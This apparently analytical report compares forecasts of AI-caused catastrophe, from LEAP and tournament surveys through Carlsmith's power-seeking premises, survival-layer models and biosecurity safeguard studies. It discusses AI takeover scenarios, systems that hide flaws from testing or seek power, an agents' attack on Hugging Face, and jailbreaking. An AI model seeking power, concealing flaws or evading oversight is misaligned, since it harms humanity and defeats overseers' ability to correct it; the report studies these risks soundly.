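FRI now runs a standing panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts, and FRI puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts are a broader group than the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveys. Of the 277 who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 did research at policy think tanks.

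The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest LEAP forecasts on catastrophe, from May and June 2026. As in the tournament, catastrophe meant more than 10% of people dying within five years because of AI. FRI asked for separate forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

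| Median LEAP expert: AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An overall baseline would need the probability of each scenario, including anything in between. An earlier LEAP question seemed to supply those probabilities, but it had asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported their answers as ordinary probabilities, then corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP* after criticism on a forum. If the risk under middling progress falls between the two columns, the overall figure for 2100 is between 2% and 10%, and probably below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022.

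Superforecasters have largely come to share experts' expectations about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between the two groups, with experts expecting somewhat more progress where they differed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than experts did. Using a demanding definition, and assuming it arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters were also more pessimistic about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%.

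None of this shows that the gap on extinction has closed, because the summary of the 2026 forecasts gives only the experts' medians for the larger catastrophe. The survey also ended on June 10, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack was roughly the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics of 2023 had asked for, although an attack on one company falls well short of an AI that can survive on its own and resist being switched off.

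Other skilled forecasters have given much higher estimates than the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, and Metaculus, a public website that pools its users' predictions, both put AI risk above the average superforecaster's estimate. Alexander had singled out both for strong results in his own forecasting contest. Thirteen Samotsvety forecasters gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came first. The commenter conceded that so few examples prove little and that he may have noticed the ones that suited his own view. Metaculus questions about extinction also have an incentive problem, because users can't be rewarded for correctly predicting it.

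### Researchers and forecasters side by side

The estimates concern different events and different dates, so the raw numbers can mislead. All of those below are elicited judgements.

| Group and year | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | to 2100 | 3% |
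| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | to 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | to 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | to 2100 | 0.12% |

The researchers' 5% is compatible with the tournament experts' 3%, because the researchers were asked about a broader outcome over a period about two decades longer. (Their 10% median from December 2024 had no time limit and came two years after the tournament.) So the difference that needs explaining is between the 3% and the 0.38% that two groups gave in answer to the same question in the same months.

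A broader definition would raise the superforecasters' figure, but probably not to 5%. To reach 5%, they would have to assign a 4.6% probability to takeovers that spare most people, 12 times what they assign to extinction. In Christiano's guesses, takeovers that spare most people are about as likely as those that kill most people. The same ratio would put the superforecasters' figure at around 0.8%.

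The gap between 0.12% and 20% is far larger, but FRI chose those people because they disagreed, so it shows how far apart informed people can be rather than how far apart the two professions are. The gap still matters when estimating how much risk a measure would avert. A measure that removed 40% of the risk would avert 8 percentage points on the concerned group's median and about 0.05 percentage points on the sceptics'.

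### Why the estimates differ

Selection probably explains some of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas about the future. But AI Impacts found its respondents through their conference papers, not through any movement, and their answers were close to those of the tournament's AI experts. For selection to explain both results, the effective altruists would have to have raised the tournament experts' estimates, and a separate bias would have to have raised the survey's. Low response rates make that possible, but it seems unlikely.

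Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title by accurately forecasting questions that resolve within a couple of years, and the world usually changes little in that time. Rosenberg and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to this assumption. The sceptics started from the view that the world tends to change slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both are base rates, but nobody can say which past cases resemble advanced AI. The groups also disagreed about long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought had a poor record.

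A difference in the expected speed of AI progress is easier to check, because FRI asked participants after the tournament to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070.

| Extinction risk (medians) | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no supposition | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
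| Extinction by 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The baselines differ from the earlier ones because only some participants answered and the follow-up questions did not define extinction. Assuming the same arrival date reduced the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' risk estimates by only about a third. Extending the forecast period by another century removed most of the rest. This fits the 2023 project, in which both sides expected very capable AI by 2100 but the sceptics expected its consequences to take much longer. So as superforecasters move their arrival dates earlier, as they have since 2022, their risk estimates should rise but could easily remain below the experts'.

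How forecasters expect society to respond to AI risk may matter as much as speed, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues list it among the main sources. Some sceptics thought that AI experts underrate the safeguards society will adopt and how much even imperfect ones would help. If that is why the sceptics' estimates are low, their 0.12% figure already includes the effect of those safeguards. An estimate of the risk with no effort to reduce it would have settled this, but FRI did not ask either group for one.

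Experts and superforecasters now agree on the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median forecast in each group was 50% in the 2026 survey. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released. Forecasters in the survey who doubted that AI could kill a tenth of humanity often expected smaller disasters to provoke protective rules first.

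### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
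| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result may slightly exaggerate the error. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond any system, so the gold depended partly on which problems came up that year. This caveat doesn't apply to the other three results.

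For each of the four results, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. All four reflect the same surprise about how fast language models improved, so counting them as a single piece of evidence favours the experts' picture of AI progress by a factor of perhaps two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that requires the results to be independent, and they are far from it. Beliefs about whether AI progress leads to extinction are separate, and none of these questions tested them.

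The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only about AI. Their better accuracy there looks more like the result of a general expectation of rapid change than of superior insight.

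Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. FRI also found correlations close to zero between individuals' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. The record is therefore no good reason to dismiss either group. Individual participants also did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". This is weak evidence for the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly, because many of the questions were about unlikely events over two or three years, where predicting no change is nearly always right.

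The record does weaken one reason for a low estimate, the belief that AI would advance slowly. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Anyone who reached 0.38% largely through forecasts like that should now raise their estimate. The result of a mathematics contest gives much less reason to raise an estimate based on how hard it would be to kill billions of people.

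### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. AI extinction has no earlier cases and no theory from which to calculate a probability, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Expressing that judgement as a percentage makes it look better founded than it is.

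Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster's record does not show whether their estimates of rare events are reliable, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes errors about such events. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. Under the usual squared-error score, the mistake adds an expected penalty of (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Answering 50% to a single question brings a penalty of 0.25, about 3,000 times as much. A person who exaggerated every remote danger tenfold could therefore still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

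FRI's own results are good evidence for their view. When FRI asked members of the public about the chance of extinction, the median was 5% if they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. An FRI employee commenting on the announcement thought that the answer format would affect tournament participants less, which is likely, but FRI had not tested them. The tournament's designers also had doubts before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" in this area, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find.

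Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, still argues for explicit numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that people who debate these policies already assume the risks are big enough to matter, but rarely say how big. Published estimates give them something to disagree with, even if both experts and superforecasters turn out to be wrong. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's numbers as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes, while warning that they may not be correct.

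Another reply is that many decisions do not need a precise number. One participant in the 2023 project thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as for a 25% chance. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed about the risk from AI by a factor of eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major dangers.

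The critics and the forecasters also have some common ground, since Narayanan co-authored the LEAP paper. Most LEAP forecasts can be checked within a few years, and a person can help collect them without trusting any estimate of the probability of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 0.38% or 3% as a measurement. But whether a government bans a technology or ignores it, its policy implies some view of the danger, even if it refuses to name a probability. Their own advice is to look for policies that hold up across the range of risk estimates, which requires having a range. Suppose again that a measure removes 40% of the risk, and count 800,000 expected deaths for each basis point of extinction risk. On the sceptics' median of 0.12%, the measure would save about 3.8 million lives in expectation, so even a sceptic should want it if it is cheap. On the lowest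 estimate among the sceptics, 0.0001%, it would save about 3,200. Whether something as costly as a long halt to AI development is worthwhile could well depend on which of these estimates is right.

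## Estimates of baseline risk built from a chain of conditions

A forecaster who answers 1% and a researcher who answers 10% may disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, or how well governments will respond, and the two numbers don't reveal which. One way to find out is to split the catastrophe into steps and estimate each separately. The probability that all the steps happen is then

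P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and so on for longer chains. Each factor after the first must assume that all the earlier steps have happened, which is harder than it sounds. The advantage for present purposes is that a chain also shows where a measure could break it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain is in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks whether "APS" systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as science, engineering or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

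1. **Timelines, 65%.** It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives, 80%.** There are strong incentives to build them. The other 20% is mainly for the chance that collections of specialised tools do the work instead.
3. **Alignment difficulty, 40%.** Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many flaws, unless a system successfully hides them.
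4. **High-impact failures, 65%.** Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. **Disempowerment, 40%.** The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe, 95%.** That loss ruins humanity's long-term prospects. Carlsmith says he has not thought about this one very much.

The running product falls from 65% to 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. All six inputs are Carlsmith's own judgements, and he says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%.

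In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises in the report. Modest changes to those figures could account for the increase, since raising each of the first five by 15% of its value (65% to about 75%, 40% to 46%, and so on) doubles the product.

### What halving a premise does

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the product, from 5.1% to 2.6%, as long as the other probabilities stay the same. The practical question is therefore which of these probabilities anyone could halve.

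Carlsmith's report doesn't cover measures to reduce the risk, but some would affect his premises. A long pause would make advanced AI less likely by 2070, though perhaps only by moving the danger past that date. Useful AI tools that don't make their own plans would weaken the incentives to build systems that do. Technical research would make alignment easier. Regulation, monitoring and international agreements would make high-impact failures rarer, and better ways to shut systems down would make disempowerment less likely. Hardly anything could change the last premise, which is mostly a judgement about what makes the future valuable.

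Lowering a premise's probability by a given number of percentage points reduces the risk more when that probability is low. A drop from 40% to 30% removes a quarter of the risk, while a drop from 80% to 70% removes an eighth.

The 5.1% baseline already takes into account the efforts Carlsmith expects people to make to reduce the risk. He gives high-impact failures a 65% chance partly because he expects smaller accidents to happen first, which would put pressure on companies and governments to act.

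A measure that halves the probability of one premise may still remove less than half of the risk. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. If that extra risk is 1.5 points and the measure doesn't reduce it, the total falls from 6.6% to 4.1%, a reducible share of 39%.

The later premises could also become more likely, because alignment research will probably solve the easier problems first. Suppose it cuts the third premise to 20%, but in the harder cases that remain, the chance of high-impact failures rises from 65% to 75% and the chance of disempowerment from 40% to 50%. The product is then 3.7%, so the research has removed 28% of the risk. These adjustments are invented, but anyone who halves the third premise and leaves the rest alone is assuming that the later ones don't change.

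### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess the report gave an overall probability. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median was about 3% and the mean about 17%, a wider gap than in the surveys of AI researchers.

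The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises, with a final round in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with Carlsmith's answers and those of three reviewers: the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosopher David Wallace, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

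| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 90% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 80% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | no answer | 70% |
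| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% | 65% | 2% | 2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% (multiplying their medians) against his 21%. Their overall estimate is lower than his because they expect people to cope with the problems that follow, and their last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They gave a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. He regards that as a question of ethics more than of forecasting, which seems right, and using his figure in place of theirs would more than double their overall estimate.

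He changed his own estimate only a little in response, because the written arguments had not persuaded him much and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the time frame. When asked to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%.

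Wallace and the engineer both put the risk at about 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons, which a survey of overall estimates would not show. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070 but thinks they would do great damage if someone did. The engineer expects the systems to be built but thinks people will catch the failures before they get large. A measure that capped the chance of high-impact failures at 10% would remove 89% of the risk in Wallace's estimate and none of the risk in the engineer's.

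### Survival stories

Instead of asking what must go wrong, a philosopher could ask what might save us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways that humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
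- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They treat the four as layers of protection that must all fail for a catastrophe to occur. Its probability is therefore the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. Their time frame is a few thousand years. Their definition of catastrophe includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, and humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices. It is narrower than AI takeover because it excludes cases where AI holds political control but leaves people free in their private lives.

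Cappelen and his co-authors use several imaginary characters as examples. The first four columns give the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones fail.

| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
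| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the method works, but they also show how fast disagreements compound. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

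Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the total below 5%, which they regard as a strong position. Carlsmith was originally more confident than that. His remaining premises give a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if APS systems arrive and the incentives are strong. But he was looking only as far as 2070, and a longer period matters a great deal for oversight, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster over a thousand years.

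Each route to survival requires different work. If a technical plateau is coming, nobody needs to prevent an AI catastrophe, and safety researchers should concentrate on smaller harms such as misinformation. If we are hoping for a cultural plateau, we should prepare to use an AI accident to secure a ban. Alignment requires technical research and treating AI systems well enough that they have less reason to fight us. Cappelen and his co-authors even suggest investing in space, so that people and machines would compete less for resources. Oversight requires tools such as lie detectors for AI and shutdown switches that work reliably.

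On the "alignment fan's" numbers, raising the chance of a cultural plateau from 20% to 40% lowers the risk from 21.6% to 16.2%, while raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 70% lowers it to 13%. The same 20-point increase removes more risk when it goes to the layer that was already most likely to work, because it eliminates a larger share of that layer's remaining chance of failure.

Strengthening one layer can weaken another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster there is no ban, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose, using the "alignment fan" estimates, that better oversight raised that layer's chance of success from 40% to 50% but, by preventing accidents, lowered the chance of a ban from 20% to 10%. The risk would fall only to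 20.3%, instead of the 18% it would reach if the chance of a ban stayed the same. This is a poor reason to let accidents happen, since preventing one certainly saves the people it would have hurt, while its effect on the chance of a ban may be tiny. According to the paper, no ban prompted by an accident has yet held back a technology for anything like a thousand years.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

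Critics say the main weakness of Carlsmith's method is the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps lowers the estimate. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't reach a total above 53% with six steps, or 35% with ten, whatever the evidence. Catastrophe might also happen without every premise being true, which is why Carlsmith calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound.

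He tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he says he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. Comparing the product of people's answers to each step with their direct answer for the overall risk is more informative. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but his direct answer was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, against a direct answer of 1%, although multiplying medians would distort the result even if each person were consistent. In a survey of 42 people for Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, average answers to six similar steps multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. The product is lower in all three comparisons, by between a fifth and four fifths. Multiplying may bias people's estimates downwards, or their direct answers may include disasters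 the steps leave out.

The survival stories have the same problem, because they also multiply probabilities of failure. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working lowers the moderate optimist's risk estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%. Soares made the opposite complaint about Carlsmith's report, arguing that survival is what requires many things to go right, so the chain should consist of the conditions for survival. If humanity had to get six things right, each with an 80% chance, it would have only a 26% chance of surviving. Probability theory doesn't favour either framing. The choice depends on whether humanity would survive if any one of these things went right, or only if all of them did.

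Dependence between steps causes a related error. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careless world, each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance, and in a careful one, each has a 20% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those averages gives 12.5%. The true figure is 26%, because almost all of the risk is in the careless world. Each step that occurs is evidence that the world is careless, so a forecaster who conditioned properly would give 50% for the first step, 68% for the second and about 76% for the third, but few people make adjustments that large in their heads.

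### Bates's 1.6%

Bates, whose background is in health economics, thinks by contrast that people who multiply probabilities *over*estimate the risk, because they ignore how uncertain each step is. His survey asked about catastrophe from out-of-control AI once someone has invented artificial general intelligence, with no end date. He then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. In each world, he picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together.

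A single low draw can greatly reduce a world's risk, and no high draw can offset it. For example, four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final draw of 100% leaves that unchanged. As a result, about half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the risks (found by averaging their logarithms and converting back) was about 1.6%.

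Bates concludes from this that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think, but that doesn't follow. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The geometric mean is 1.7%, close to his, but the chance of catastrophe is the simple average, 15%. The simulation can't have changed this average much either. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so it should be near the original 18.7%, and Bates says that a simple average gives perhaps 15%.

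Bates warns that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. If people who give low answers to one question tend to give low answers to the rest, as seems likely, then mixing their answers at random produces too many worlds with middling risk. Allowing for this correlation would raise the simple average but not change the geometric mean, which is another reason not to read 1.6% as the chance of disaster.

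His argument is stronger as a case for research. In the example with two possible risks, the same measure would avert 300 times as much if the higher figure, 30%, is correct, so finding out which figure is correct before paying for the measure would be worth a lot. Bates found that the most informative step was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. His simulated worlds are combinations of survey answers, though, so they mostly show where respondents disagree, and the respondents could all be wrong.

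### A check from outside

These chains all start from a scenario about AI, whereas *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* starts from *reference classes*, groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. Freitas-Groff looks at how often those events ended badly. Depending on how he combines the classes, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%.

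| Reference class | Average rate of extinction or serious failure |
|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent species | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems, extrapolated | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

No invention has caused human extinction, so the 3.9% depends heavily on the starting assumption. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, *n* harmless inventions imply a risk of 0.5 / (*n* + 1) for the next one. Eighty-one harmless inventions give 0.6%, the bottom of his range for this class. Another common starting assumption, which treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives about twice the risk from the same history.

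He also estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling, at 16–26% on average, and suggests that existential risk lies between the extinction and control figures. Carlsmith's estimate without his timelines premise, 7.9%, falls in that range. This is a weak test, because many other estimates would also fall there and a share of resources isn't a probability of catastrophe, but it does count against extreme confidence in either direction. Critics of reference classes complain that each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the choice reveals that the high estimates rely on what humans did to other animals.

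The classes involve very different levels of precaution. Nobody had a programme to protect mammoths, while the defect rates for drugs and cars come from industries with regulators and recalls. An average over all the classes doesn't estimate the risk with no safety effort or the risk with the expected effort, so there is no clear way to calculate from it how much risk could be averted.

### Preventing a catastrophe or recovering from it

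Carlsmith's fifth premise requires humanity both to lose power and never to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate these two events in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They trace a path from a hazardous use of AI, through its spread and people's failure to stop it, to a civilisation-scale disaster. The disaster becomes existential if preservation or recovery also fails. They give no probabilities, and they warn that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path.

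The distinction matters because the chance of losing control can be higher than the existential risk. Suppose Carlsmith's 40% is the product of a 60% chance that humanity loses control at least for a time after high-impact failures and a two-thirds chance that the loss is then permanent. The overall chance of losing control is then 8.1%, while the existential risk is still 5.1%.

| Measure | Chance of losing control | Existential risk |
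|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Prevention: halves the chance of losing control | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Recovery: halves the chance that the loss is permanent | 8.1% | 2.6% |

Both measures would halve existential risk. But the recovery measure doesn't make the disaster less likely, and the disaster might kill billions of people. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future could be indifferent between the two, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today should strongly prefer the prevention measure.

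What counts as recovery also depends on the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Stockpiles and shelters might help some people survive a collapse, but they would do little for a society that had gradually handed its decisions to machines. This handover could happen without a sudden disaster, and so without the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. A society could guard against it by keeping the power to overrule or replace the systems, and institutions capable of using that power.

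Prevention and recovery may also fail together, because they can rely on the same governments, power grids and communications. An AI system that had defeated the people trying to stop it might already have disabled much of what they would need to rebuild. The loss would then be more likely to be permanent than an estimate based on ordinary disasters suggests, and a recovery plan that depended on the same governments and infrastructure would remove less of the risk.

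## Asking experts how much risk a measure would remove

Halving one of Carlsmith's premises halves his estimate, but that is arithmetic and doesn't tell anyone whether a real measure could do it. One way to find out is to ask people who know the subject for two probabilities, one without the measure and one with it:

reducible share = (risk without the measure − risk with it) / risk without the measure

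Researchers have rarely put such questions to experts, and the fullest study concerned epidemics, not existential catastrophe.

Asking experts how much priority safety research should get doesn't show how much risk they think it would remove. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more safety research. A respondent who puts the risk at 20% and thinks the extra research would remove a twentieth of it expects to avert 1 percentage point, as does one who puts the risk at 2% and thinks the research would remove half. The two may well give the same answer about priority, though their estimates of the reducible share differ by a factor of ten. A third might expect almost no reduction and still want more research because it is cheap.

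### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the experts as a mixture of laboratory scientists and think-tank researchers. Most had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. FRI asked everyone for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if language models reached various levels of ability.

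In two of these scenarios, AI had enabled non-experts to make live influenza virus, 10% of them in one scenario and 50% in the other. For both, FRI also asked what the risk would be with safeguards in place. Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

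| Situation | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No supposition about AI | 0.3% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards | 0.4% |

The AI capability adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk of an epidemic, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points. That is 89% of the added risk and 68% of the total 1.25% risk. The 89% better describes how far the safeguards undo the effect of AI. Multiplying the total risk by 89% instead of 68% would count the safeguards as preventing epidemics that AI had nothing to do with.

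The right baseline for the 0.4% is the 1.25%. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.4% shortly after a higher risk of 1.5%, and comparing those two makes the safeguards look slightly more effective. The 1.5% is for other scenarios, including one in which AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments.

Even that comparison uses two medians, which can imply a share that few of the experts would accept. Suppose safeguards would lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.4% according to one expert, from 1.25% to 1.2% according to a second, and from 5% to 0.1% according to a third. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, and imply that safeguards would remove 68% of the risk. The experts' own shares are 20%, 4% and 98%, with a median of 20%. Real experts probably disagree less than this, but researchers who want the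 typical share should calculate it for each expert first.

The 1.25% may also include some chance that the safeguards are put in place anyway, as with the treaty in the first section. If the experts thought that chance was one in five, the risk with no safeguards would be about 1.46%, and the safeguards would remove 73% of it. This problem matters less than the one with medians.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated what AI can do in biology. Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the team of virologists until after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. In contrast, forecasters overestimated how much language models would help novices with practical laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing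 a virus, and randomly assigned some of them to use language models as well as the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with the predictions of 77 forecasters. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete the three core tasks, and 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

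The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so its result may already be too low for newer ones. Still, one in twenty novices finishing the core tasks is far from a scenario in which half of all non-experts can make influenza. Neither finding tests the 68%, which depends on how well the safeguards work once AI has such abilities.

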